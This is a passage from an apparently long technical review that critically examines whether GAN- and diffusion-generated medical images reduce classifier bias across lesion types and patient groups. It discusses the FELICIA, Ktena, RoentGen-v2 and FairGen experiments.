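A biased site would also have to calculate FID against its own archive, so a generator that copied the archive's imbalance would get the best possible score. The rare group usually has too few real images for a separate FID. Kumarasinghe and colleagues estimate that calculating FID takes about 2,048 real and 2,048 generated images, and only the most common of their seven lesion types had that many real ones.

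Generated images with better FID can even produce worse classifiers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, saved ten versions of a GAN that generated retinal photographs of people with glaucoma. They added each version's images to the training set of a glaucoma classifier. Versions with better FID tended to produce worse classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean that a better FID always came with a worse classifier. Seven versions of a diffusion model showed no significant link between FID and classifier performance. Wu and colleagues suggest that the images may have become less varied or included too few difficult cases, but they did not establish the cause.

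Kumarasinghe and colleagues found that choosing a generator setting by FID helped on average but not for the rarest lesions. They compared classifiers trained only on synthetic images from the setting with the best FID with classifiers trained on random draws from all 16 settings. The average F2 score was 0.511 with FID and 0.475 with random draws. For vascular lesions, choosing by FID raised the score from 0.548 to 0.680. For dermatofibromas, benign skin growths with only 92 real training images, the score fell from 0.156 to 0.137, a difference that was not significant. The setting with the best FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs, so choosing by FID could increase the risk of exposing patients.

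### Testing on synthetic images

Because real test images of small groups are scarce, some researchers generate test data too. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) does this for hospital measurements over time. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested COVID-19 classifiers on generated chest CT slices. Their diffusion model generates each slice from a text prompt giving age, sex and diagnosis. They also used generated images for training, but the classifiers in this experiment had trained only on real ones.

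In one study, researchers tested five classifiers on a large real set (71,037 slices from 746 patients), a small real set (16,761 slices from 187 other patients) and synthetic sets the same size as the large real set. They treated results on the large real set as the truth and checked how closely results on each of the others matched them for groups defined by sex and age. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all the correct and incorrect predictions into one number, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two test sets put the groups in the same order.

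| Agreement with the large real test set | Synthetic test set | Small real test set |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of groups, by MCC | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation of groups, by sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Average MCC error, groups with under 1,500 slices in the small real set | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| Average MCC error, groups with 1,500 or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

The synthetic images gave the correct ranking of the groups, but their estimates were closer than those from the small real set only for groups with few real slices. Patients in the small set averaged 90 slices each, so even 1,500 slices is a small sample of about 17 patients. The ranking covers only seven groups, and the rank correlation was 0.43 on a third measure, the area under the precision–recall curve.

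The comparison also favours the synthetic images. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the generator on 62,829 slices, 72% of the pool they later divided into the two real test sets. The generator had therefore learned from many of the patients in the large set, but the small real set shared no patients with the large one. A hospital with a small test set would need a similarly large collection from elsewhere to train its own generator. Control over age was also weak. A separate network recognised the intended age band in only 33–37% of the synthetic slices, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five bands.

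Ibrahim and colleagues advise setting the threshold on real images and using the same threshold on synthetic ones. With the default threshold of 0.5, the overall MCC was 0.047 lower on synthetic images than on real ones. With a threshold chosen on real validation images, the difference was 0.026. Tuning the threshold on the synthetic images themselves would shrink the difference further, but would hide part of the error that comes from using synthetic images.

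A hospital should not train and test a classifier on images from the same generator, because the label overfitting that DuMont Schütte and colleagues described would inflate its test score.

### What to compare against

A gain also depends on what the researchers compare it with. To show that borrowing from another hospital helped a subgroup, a study needs at least four baselines, tuned as carefully as the new method:

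- A classifier trained on the site's real images without augmentation, to show whether the synthetic images help at all.
- Oversampling, which repeats the rare real images during training. Lin and colleagues found that this made classifiers fairer in some cases. If it works as well as the synthetic images, the site gained only balance from them.
- A local GAN that adds the same number of images. The linked generator's advantage over it is the best estimate of what came from the other hospital.
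- A classifier trained on the pooled real images of all the sites. Hospitals usually can't do this, but researchers who simulate the sites can, and it shows how much there was to gain.

Suppose accuracy on the missing group is 60% with the site's own images, 66% with a linked generator and 80% with pooled real images. The linked generator then provides 6 of the 20 points that pooling real images would add.

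## What did the FELICIA experiments find?

In two simulations, FELICIA's images improved the classifier at a biased site, clearly for everyday photographs but with mixed results for skin lesions. On the lesions, AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and the classifier gave far fewer false alarms on the benign moles that the site lacked, but it missed more cancers than a classifier trained on the site's own images.

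Rajotte and colleagues compared FELICIA with the biased site's real images and with a local GAN in both simulations. They did not compare it with oversampling or with pooled real images, so the results can't show how much of the possible gain FELICIA achieved.

### Cats and dogs against deer and horses

The first simulation used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes. The classifier had to tell cats and dogs from deer and horses. Two simulated sites held the same number of images. The helping site had equal numbers of all four animals. The biased site had equal numbers of cats and dogs, but the researchers varied β, the share of deer among its deer and horse images. At β = 0.1, nine in ten of those images would show horses. The cat-and-dog class and the deer-and-horse class stayed the same size, so counting the images in each would not reveal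 the bias.

The researchers trained a small neural network on each of three datasets: the biased site's real images, those images plus images from a local GAN, and those images plus images from the site's FELICIA generator. They tested each version on real photographs with equal numbers of deer and horses, and plotted accuracy against β for all images, for deer alone and for horses alone.

With real images alone, accuracy fell as β moved away from one half, and the drop was in images of whichever animal had become scarce. Adding images from the local GAN did not help. Adding FELICIA's images gave higher accuracy than either alternative, and the gap was largest when the bias was greatest.

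This pattern is roughly what the idealised formula predicts. At β = 0.1, a perfect local GAN would make 10% deer, while a linked generator with λ = 1 would make about 21%. Training the classifier on equal numbers of real images and images from the linked generator would then raise the share of deer from 10% to about 16%. That is an increase of more than half, though still far from balanced.

Some of FELICIA's lead could come from extra data. The helping site had as many images as the biased one, so the linked generators learned from twice as much data as the local GAN, which could improve the images even with no bias to correct. But the lead grew with the bias, and that is better evidence than the lead itself that FELICIA supplied images of the missing animal.

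### The skin lesion test

The medical simulation used HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 skin lesion images. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, sort the lesions into seven diagnostic groups, and Rajotte and colleagues used four of them. The two benign groups are melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles) and benign keratoses, which include "senile warts" and sun spots. The two cancers are melanoma, the deadliest type of skin cancer, and basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads but destroys the surrounding tissue if untreated.

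In the published version of the study, the task was to separate benign lesions from cancer. The biased site had 300 benign images and 300 cancer images. Nevi were the underrepresented subgroup, with only 10 of the benign images, while the other 290 were keratoses. The cancer images included 150 of each type.

The researchers reduced every image to 64 × 64 pixels and trained the linked conditional GANs for 100,000 epochs with various pairs of coupling weights. They used a balanced set of real images to choose the best pair and the best version of the generator. They then trained a small classifier only on that generator's images and tested it on other real images. The table gives the median results from repeating this process with different random splits. The last two rows are calculated from the four accuracies above them.

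| Measure | Real images | Local GAN | FELICIA, equal λ | FELICIA, separate λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on melanocytic nevi (benign, scarce) | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy on benign keratoses | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on melanoma | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy on basal cell carcinoma | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Worst-subgroup accuracy | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
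| Subgroup gap | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Rajotte and colleagues conclude that FELICIA improved accuracy on nevi "without significantly affecting the other subgroups" and kept performance more balanced across subgroups. The claim about balance holds when FELICIA is compared with the local GAN, whose accuracies ranged from 0.39 to 0.74. It barely holds in comparison with the site's real images, since the gap between subgroups only fell from 0.23 to 0.22.

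Worst-subgroup accuracy was 0.51 both with real images and with FELICIA, but the worst subgroup changed from nevi, which are harmless moles, to melanoma, a deadly skin cancer. Accuracy on basal cell carcinoma also fell by nine points, so it is hard to say that the other subgroups were unaffected.

The collection has 6,705 nevi, 1,099 benign keratoses, 1,113 melanomas and 514 basal cell carcinomas. If the table's accuracies held for all of these lesions, switching from real images to FELICIA's would prevent about 1,560 false alarms, but the classifier would miss about 90 more cancers. Overall accuracy would rise from 53% to 69%. A clinic might accept that tradeoff for a tool that sorts a long waiting list, but probably not for one that decides who gets a biopsy.

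### Better recognition or fewer alarms?

Raising the threshold for labelling a lesion as cancer also produces fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. With the four lesion types weighted equally, the classifier labelled about 55% of lesions as cancer when trained on real images, about 45% with FELICIA's images, and 38% with the local GAN's.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose the real-image classifier's scores for each lesion type follow a bell curve, all with the same width. Raising the threshold by t standard deviations would then change the accuracy A_g on type g to

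$$A_g' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(A_g) + t\big) \ \text{for benign types}, \qquad A_g' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(A_g) - t\big) \ \text{for cancers}$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With t = 0.28, the real-image classifier would label the same share of lesions as cancer as the FELICIA one did.

| Lesion type | Real images, as tested | Real images, higher threshold (calculated) | FELICIA, separate λ |
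|---|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevi | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Benign keratoses | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Melanoma | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

On these assumptions, the hospital could have achieved about half of the 22-point gain on nevi by raising the threshold, without any generator. The other half is a real improvement. FELICIA's classifier is also seven points better on melanoma than the real-image classifier would be at the higher threshold, and about equal on the other two types. Nevi and melanomas both develop from pigment cells and can look alike, so one would hope for improvement on these two types in particular. The rise in AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also suggests better recognition.

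The local GAN does worse in the same calculation. With t = 0.46, the real-image classifier would match the share of cancer labels given by the classifier trained on the local GAN's images. Its average accuracy over the four types would then be about 59%, compared with 57.5% for the GAN-trained classifier. Despite its apparent success on nevi, the local GAN therefore did not make the classifier better at telling lesions apart.

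### Did the nevi come from the helping site?

On nevi, the missing subgroup, the local GAN scored 0.74 after training on only ten of them, and FELICIA, which could also draw on the helping site, scored 0.73. Accuracy on nevi can't show that FELICIA transferred anything about them, because a classifier that tends to call lesions benign gets that score whether or not it has learned what nevi look like.

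The evidence for borrowing comes from the results on cancers. FELICIA beat the local GAN by 12 points on melanoma and 13 on basal cell carcinoma, with nearly the same accuracy on benign lesions. This may be because realistic nevi among the benign training images taught the classifier to tell moles from melanomas, or because the link improved every kind of image by letting the generators learn from more data. Rajotte and colleagues describe the local GAN's images as very low in quality and lacking in variety, and the earlier work by Rajotte and Ng found that the link helps small sites even when there is no bias to correct.

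The published table has no AUC for nevi against the two cancers. It also has no run with a balanced first site (150 nevi and 150 keratoses), which would show how much FELICIA gains from extra data alone.

Separate coupling weights gave an AUC two points higher and an accuracy on melanoma four points higher than equal weights, which agrees with the idealised formula. But searching over pairs of weights gave the researchers many more settings to choose from than searching over a single weight, so part of the advantage may come from the wider search.

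### When melanoma was the scarce type

A January 2021 preprint by Rajotte and colleagues describes a different version of the skin lesion test, in which the biased site had too few melanoma images. This bias is more dangerous because it leads the classifier to miss cancers. The researchers also tested adding the synthetic images to a hospital's real ones, which is how a hospital would be more likely to use them.

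Classifiers trained on both real and FELICIA images had a higher AUC than classifiers trained on real images alone, but only after about 20,000 epochs of GAN training and only at coupling weights below 7.

The preprint supports FELICIA as a supplement to real images, but an overall AUC can't show whether melanoma classification improved. The published table has results for each lesion type, but only for synthetic images used alone, and combining them with real images would be the most useful approach. Classifiers trained on real images were more accurate on both cancers, while those trained on FELICIA's images were more accurate on nevi. A classifier trained on both might keep the strengths of each, or its accuracy might fall halfway between theirs.

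### How weak the classifier was

All of these classifiers performed poorly. The one trained on real images was only 57% accurate on benign keratoses, in a two-way task where guessing gives 50%. The site had 290 examples of benign keratoses, and a shortage of nevi can't explain the low accuracy on them.

Part of the problem was probably the classifier, a small network trained from scratch. Developers now usually start from a network pretrained on a large image collection. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024), which introduces a skin-image model called PanDerm, reports that four such networks reached AUCs between 0.81 and 0.86 on a de-duplicated version of HAM10000 with only 5% of the training labels. That is at most about 500 images, fewer than the 600 at FELICIA's biased site. The comparison is loose, because the task was different and the labelled images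 did not have the same deliberate bias. Still, all four networks, including an ordinary one pretrained on everyday photographs, scored well above FELICIA's 0.69.

When trained with all the labels, current models do well on the full seven-way diagnosis. In *ADAPT*, Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu (2026) fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on HAM10000 and tested them on 1,512 other images. The networks' F1 scores, averaged over the seven diagnoses, ranged from 0.77 to 0.85.

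Image size may have mattered too. HAM10000's images are 600 × 450 pixels, so shrinking them to 64 × 64 keeps about 1.5% of the pixels. Dermatologists rely on fine lines, dots and colour patterns that largely vanish at that size. A hospital with a pretrained classifier and full-size images would start from a much stronger baseline, so FELICIA's ten-point gain in AUC over a weak baseline is little guide to how much it would help there.

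### Two hospitals made from one collection

Rajotte and colleagues ran everything on a single system and created both sites by splitting HAM10000. They say the effect of running FELICIA across separate sites still needs investigation.

The division of the data left the helping site with hardly more cancers than the biased site. The four lesion types include 1,627 cancers. By the study's counts, 1,000 of these were held out and 300 went to the biased site, which leaves about 327 for the helping site. DuMont Schütte and colleagues found that steady results required about 3,000 images of each kind. Both sites had far fewer, so both types of cancer were probably too scarce at either site to generate good images. This could help explain why FELICIA's images did worse on cancers than the real ones.

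Nevi were also an odd choice for the missing type, because a skin clinic with almost no ordinary moles would be unusual. They make up 86% of the collection's nevi and keratoses combined, which made it easy to supply the helping site with them. A real hospital would more often lack a lesion that is rare everywhere, or a group of patients who go to other hospitals.

HAM10000 already contains images from two real sites. Tschandl and colleagues collected 7,756 images at a referral centre in Vienna, whose patients often have many moles, and 2,259 at a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia, whose patients typically have severe sun damage. Nevi make up 76% of the Vienna images and 36% of the Queensland ones, while basal cell carcinoma makes up 3% and 13%, respectively. Splitting the dataset by site would have tested FELICIA on sites that differ in both patients and equipment, as real partners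 do.

Equipment could also have affected the results of the artificial division. One camera system in Vienna, MoleMax, supplied 3,720 of the 6,705 nevi but only 124 of the 1,099 keratoses, 24 of the 1,113 melanomas and two of the 514 basal cell carcinomas. A generator that learned the look of MoleMax images would make benign lesions that resemble most of the nevi in the test set. The classifier could then do well on nevi by recognising the camera, which wouldn't help at a hospital with different equipment. Rajotte and colleagues' results can't rule this out.

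HAM10000 also has several photographs of many lesions. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, count 7,470 separate lesions among its 10,015 images. They found that a popular miniature version of the collection, whose creators had ignored the repeats, shared 641 lesions between its training and test sets. Rajotte and colleagues shuffled individual images, which can put the same lesion in both the training and the test images and inflate scores. This probably helped the real-image classifier at least as much as the others, since it trained on the photographs directly, so it is unlikely to explain FELICIA's lead. Shuffling can also put photographs of one lesion at both sites, making the sites more alike than two hospitals would be.

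Finally, the subgroups in both experiments are types of object or lesion, each belonging to a single class. A patient group contains both sick and healthy people, so a generator has to learn what both diseased and healthy cases look like in that group. The FELICIA experiments did not test whether it can.

No independent team appears to have repeated either experiment. Rajotte and colleagues said in 2021 that they were adapting FELICIA to a more advanced GAN, for CT scans, X-rays and tissue slides at physically separate sites. In *Synthetic data as an enabler for machine learning applications in medicine* (2022), Rajotte, Bergen and colleagues advise evaluating synthetic data for each subgroup before releasing it, because a generator may ignore an underrepresented group completely. Their case study generated PET scans with a different GAN, trained on a single dataset, and they describe generation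 across many hospitals as something that could be built.

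## Does it work for patient groups such as skin tone, sex, age and race?

Adding synthetic images narrowed the gaps between patient groups in most studies that measured them, usually without lowering accuracy for the best-served group. However, nearly all of these studies used diffusion models rather than GANs, and most trained the generator only on the same collection as the classifier. They are therefore better evidence for adding synthetic images than for using ones from another hospital.

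Few GAN studies have tested patient groups, and the clearest example is still Burlina and colleagues' work with edited retinal images. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) mentions early work that used GANs to make lesion images with darker pigmentation, but warns that the clinical accuracy of synthetic images across skin types is largely unverified.

### What carries over from diffusion models to GANs

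To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise ε to a training image x. After t steps of noise the image is x_t, and the network ε_θ tries to predict the noise they added. If c is a description of the image, such as the diagnosis and the patient's sex, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,\varepsilon}\big[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\big]$$

A diffusion model's training loss includes every training image, so a network that ignores a group with 5% of the images does badly on 5% of its task. A GAN's generator can leave out the same group with almost no increase in its loss. Diffusion models should therefore be less likely to leave out rare patients, and a GAN might not match their results for these groups.

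Findings about the classifier, such as how best to combine real and synthetic images, are more likely to carry over, because a classifier trains the same way no matter which generator made its images. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) expect the method in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* to work with any generator that accepts a label and makes good, varied images. FELICIA's 64 × 64 lesion images probably don't meet that standard.

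Most of the later studies also start from Stable Diffusion, which, unlike a hospital's own GAN, has already been trained on outside data. None of the diffusion models has anything like FELICIA's central discriminator, so we can't tell from them whether linking generators works.

### One site's diagnoses, several sites' images

Ktena and colleagues came closest to testing a biased site that borrows data from other hospitals. They assumed that one source has images with diagnoses, while others may have images that no expert has labelled. The generator trains on all the images, along with the diagnosis and, in some versions, the hospital or a patient trait such as sex. Where an image has no label, the researchers fill that input with zeros so the generator can still learn from the image's appearance.

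They then generate images with the original mix of diagnoses but equal numbers from each hospital or patient group, and train the classifier f on real and synthetic images together:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat p}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Ktena and colleagues chose the share of real images in the training data by trying several values on validation images. The best share was 50% for tissue slides, 25% for skin photographs and zero for chest X-rays.

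The skin experiment covered 27 conditions, with labelled images from 16,530 cases at a remote dermatology service in Hawaii and California. The researchers also trained the generator on unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia. To create a bias, they limited one group, defined by sex, age or skin tone, to at most 1,000 or at most 100 labelled images. They measured sensitivity for three high-risk conditions: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

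With at most 100 images of the under-represented sex, a generator given both the diagnosis and the patient's sex raised this sensitivity by 27.3% at the original service and by 63.5% on the Australian images, relative to the baseline. The gap between the sexes on the Australian images shrank by a factor of 7.5. When the bias was milder, performance at the original service declined slightly.

Ktena and colleagues compared synthetic images with a baseline network pretrained on everyday photographs and with several simpler remedies. Combinations of standard augmentations raised sensitivity but widened the gap between the sexes. Oversampling the rarer group narrowed the gap slightly. Synthetic images did better than both on the Australian data, so their benefit went beyond balancing group sizes. But none of the alternatives used the unlabelled Australian and Colombian images, so part of the advantage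 could come from training on images from the test sites.

The test for skin tone was weaker because the Australian and Colombian collections had no skin tone labels. Ktena and colleagues could compare tones only at the original service, where synthetic images narrowed the gap between them or left it unchanged. Three dermatologists also reviewed 488 generated images each and judged half of them good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, close to the 54% for other dermatologists looking at real images.

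In the tissue experiment, the subgroups were hospitals, whose slides differ mainly because they stain tissue differently. The classifier had to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Three hospitals supplied 302,436 labelled patches and 1.8 million unlabelled ones, and the classifier was then tested on slides from a hospital not used in training. A classifier trained with both synthetic images and colour augmentation was 48.5% more accurate there than one trained without any augmentation, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained with colour augmentation alone. Colour augmentation therefore accounts for most of the 48.5% gain.

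The benefit was larger where labels were scarce. Ktena and colleagues cut two of the three training hospitals to as few as 100 labelled patches each, and the synthetic images narrowed the accuracy gap between the three hospitals by 20 points (the summary of results gives 30). With one to ten labelled patches from each of those two hospitals, the method matched the baseline's performance with 1,000. This is useful for borrowing because a helping site could contribute images without paying experts to label them. But the generator was trained on pooled real images, and FELICIA's hospitals can't share theirs.

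### Chest X-rays from one hospital, tested at others

For chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues trained both the generator and the classifier on 201,055 Stanford images, with none from other hospitals. The only label the generator received was the diagnosis. On the NIH collection, a classifier trained purely on synthetic images had an average AUC 5.2% higher than the baseline across five conditions, and the AUC gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%, or 0.031. Because the average AUC rose by at least 0.026 while the gap shrank by 0.031, the better-served sex very probably gained too. The race gap fell by 31.7% at Stanford, but that figure is unreliable because some of the racial categories there contain only about 30 people.

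In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a larger scale. They adapted Stable Diffusion using about 68,000 Boston X-rays, each paired with a text giving the patient's age, race and sex and the radiologist's conclusion. The resulting model, RoentGen-v2, generates X-rays from the same kind of text. For each report in the training set, they generated eight images, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They kept an image only if existing classifiers identified the requested sex and race and estimated the age to within seven years, which left 565,154 synthetic images.

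They trained the same network in three ways: on about 66,000 real Boston images alone, on the real and synthetic images together, and by pretraining and then fine-tuning. They measured its average AUC over eight labels.

| Test images | Real images only | Joint training | Pretraining then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (same hospital) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stanford | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
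| NIH, Maryland | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| Alicante, Spain | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Training on real and generated images together raised AUC by 2.7% on average, while pretraining on generated images and then fine-tuning on real ones raised it by 6.5%. After pretraining, the classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match one trained on all 66,000. Pretraining probably worked better because real images made up only about a tenth of the joint training mixture, so the generator's mistakes affected the classifier throughout training. Fine-tuning on real images can correct those effects. Ibrahim and colleagues also found pretraining better than joint training, on chest CT scans.

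Moroianu and colleagues then compared patients grouped by two traits at once, such as Black women or men aged 40–60. The next table gives the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, with real images only and after pretraining. In the table, a missed disease means the classifier labels a sick patient's X-ray as having no finding.

| Groups | Test images | AUC gap, real only | AUC gap, pretraining | Missed-disease gap, real only | Missed-disease gap, pretraining |
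|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and race | Boston | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.210 |
| Sex and race | Stanford | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| Sex and age | Boston | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.614 | 0.519 |
| Sex and age | Stanford | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.434 | 0.346 |
| Sex and age | NIH | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.349 | 0.269 |
| Sex and age | Alicante | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 0.490 |

The AUC gap between sex-and-race groups did not change at the hospital that supplied the images, and it grew in Alicante. The confidence intervals overlap in all six pairs of AUC gaps. The gaps in the rate of missed disease shrank everywhere, and the evidence for this is stronger. However, the researchers set a new threshold for each classifier, which can change these gaps even if the classifier is no better at recognizing disease. The improved gaps are also still large. In Boston, the rate differed by 52 percentage points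 between the best-served and worst-served groups defined by sex and age.

Pretraining raised AUC for all eight sex-and-age groups on all four collections, and for all eight sex-and-race groups at Stanford. In Boston, it raised AUC for seven of the eight sex-and-race groups and did not significantly change it for Asian women.

The comparison has no oversampling baseline and no synthetic set that keeps the hospital's original mix of patients, so it can't show how much of the gain came from balancing the groups and how much from training on half a million extra X-rays. It also doesn't test whether images from other hospitals help, because every synthetic image came from a generator adapted to Boston patients. It does show that images from a generator adapted to one hospital's data can help a classifier work better at other hospitals.

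### A smaller gap with lower scores

Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, show why each group's score matters separately. They adapted Stable Diffusion to Stanford X-rays by training only a small set of added weights, then generated about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each label. Only about 10% of the images carry demographic information, so the set is balanced mainly by disease.

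Rehman and colleagues added these images to real ones from Stanford, Boston and the NIH, which raised AUC for every network they tried. One network, CXR-CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, went from 0.818 to 0.841 on Stanford images and from 0.792 to 0.858 on NIH images. They then compared versions trained on synthetic images with other models trained on real ones, such as MedCLIP. The table shows AUC by group.

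| Group | ResNet-50, synthetic images | MedCLIP, real images |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| Women | 0.892 | 0.932 |
| Asian patients | 0.895 | 0.958 |
| Black patients | 0.888 | 0.925 |
| White patients | 0.902 | 0.904 |

The model trained with synthetic images has smaller gaps between groups, but it performs worse for every group, including all four age bands. A hospital choosing between the two would serve Black patients better with the other model, despite its larger gaps. The models also differ in more than their training images, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the synthetic images.

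A fairer comparison keeps the network the same and increases the share of synthetic images. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the ResNet-50 model's AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.932, its gap between the sexes fell from 0.030 to 0.003 and its race gap fell from 0.062 to 0.010. Inconsistencies in the study's figures weaken this otherwise strong evidence. CheXNet, another comparison model, averages 0.936 across men and women in the group results but no more than 0.784 on any of the main test sets. Until someone explains the difference, the size of these gains is uncertain.

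### When the generator is biased too

Ktena and colleagues warn that a poor or biased generator can worsen disparities. It may fail to make images of a certain diagnosis in a certain group, or make only a narrow range of them. Worse, it may make incorrect ones, which train the classifier to make confident mistakes on those patients. They advise hospitals to use synthetic images only while continuing to collect real ones.

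RoentGen-v2 had the first of these problems. Moroianu and colleagues requested about 156,000 images for each racial or ethnic group, and almost all the requests for white, Black and Hispanic patients succeeded. For Asian patients, only 97,903 images passed the checks, so about 37% of the requests failed even after three more attempts. The generator was trained on only 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients, compared with 45,102 of white patients. This small number is the likely cause, although errors by the classifier that checked race could also explain the failures. Asian women were also the only group that did not gain in Boston.

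Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and tried to prevent it. They compared ordinary Stable Diffusion with their own version, *FairGen*, on skin photographs grouped by skin tone, brain MRI slices grouped by age and chest X-rays grouped by sex. FairGen shows the generator rare combinations of group and disease more often and adds a term meant to stop common classes from dominating. It also learns from doctors' choices of which image in a pair better showed the disease. Lower values in the table are better.

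| Measure | Images | Real images only | Plus Stable Diffusion | Plus FairGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in sensitivity | Skin | 7.56 | 8.19 | 2.70 |
| Gap in sensitivity | Brain MRI | 1.68 | 1.87 | 0.66 |
| Gap in sensitivity | Chest X-ray | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Range of accuracy across groups | Skin | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Range of accuracy across groups | Brain MRI | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Range of accuracy across groups | Chest X-ray | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

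Images from ordinary Stable Diffusion made the classifier less fair on skin photographs, where only 10.6% of the 2,150 images showed dark skin. They helped on chest X-rays, where the imbalance was milder and there were 14,222 images. This fits Ktena and colleagues' warning, and it suggests that a generator is most likely to do harm at the hospitals that most need one, those with small and badly imbalanced datasets.

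Li and colleagues report that FairGen improved fairness by 95.9% for skin, but this is the average of four percentage changes, and more than half of it comes from a single score that tripled from a low base. On the MRI scans, two of the four measures differ from each other by exactly 1.00 for six of the seven methods, so the two are probably not independent. The MRI data cover only 150 people.

The classifier had help besides the images. During training, Li and colleagues gave more weight to errors in whichever group was doing worse. If A_r is the current accuracy in group r and there are K groups, the weight is

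$$w_r = K \cdot \frac{1/A_r}{\sum_j 1/A_j}$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, the weights are 0.8 and 1.2, so an error in the weaker group counts one and a half times as much. A hospital could do this without any generator, and some of FairGen's gain may come from it.

FairGen does not seem to have made the classifier worse for the group it already served better. On chest X-rays, the classifier trained with ordinary Stable Diffusion images had an AUC of 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men. FairGen raised the AUC for men to 0.74, and Li and colleagues say the gap shrank mainly because the weaker group improved. Each generator was trained on the same pool of images as the classifier. In tests on three outside collections, accuracy remained competitive, but FairGen was not the best on every fairness measure, and the outside MRI test predicted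 age group instead of dementia.

For skin tone, *CIPHER* (2026) reports a similar benefit on images taken through a skin magnifier. Its diffusion images cut the AUC gap between skin tones by 0.074 (61.6%), between the sexes by 46.6% and between age groups by only 8.5%. The generator was again Stable Diffusion adapted to the type of image, not a model linking hospitals.

In the Boston X-rays, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have 47 to 92 training images, and many combinations with a rare disease have none. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) give the generator age, sex and race as separate inputs. It can then generate images of Asian women over 80, for example, by combining what it learned from other Asian patients, other women and other people over 80. To test this, they removed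 16 combinations from the training data, eight at a time, and compared the generated images with real X-rays of the removed groups.

CompDiff's images were closer to the real ones than RoentGen-v2's for all 16 combinations. Its average FID, calculated with features from a radiology network, was 2.4 lower (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.7). It was also 1.2 lower than a third generator's, but that interval just includes zero. Like Burlina and colleagues' edited retinas, the method depends on traits combining in a predictable way. Where they do, a hospital may not need to borrow images of a rare combination, as long as it has each trait in other patients.

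### Standardising scans instead of adding patients

In *Improving racial fairness in brain age models using style-transfer synthesis*, Banchieri, Zemlyanker and Iglesias (2026) narrowed racial gaps without generating new patients. Brain-age models estimate a person's age from an MRI scan, and their errors can differ between racial groups. The researchers used SuperSynth, a public tool that accepts scans of any type, to convert every participant's scan into a synthetic one with a standard resolution and contrast. The anatomy and the mix of participants stay the same, so any change in the results must come from the appearance of the scans.

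Researchers trained a network on 13 racial mixes drawn from 683 white, 605 Black and 431 Asian participants, once with the original scans and once with the converted ones. The converted scans made predictions more accurate and more equal across racial groups. Even networks trained on a single racial group had smaller racial gaps with the converted scans, and two existing, independently developed models showed the same pattern. Adding synthetic scans of minority participants to unbalanced training sets closed 61% of the gap.

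If a network trained on one group becomes fairer when only the look of the scans changes, a lack of scans from other groups can't fully explain the gap. Scanner settings or image quality probably differed between groups, as Weng and colleagues suspected for chest X-rays. A hospital with this problem should standardise its images before it looks for a partner hospital. The converted scans still contained demographic information, so the network became fairer because it used different features.

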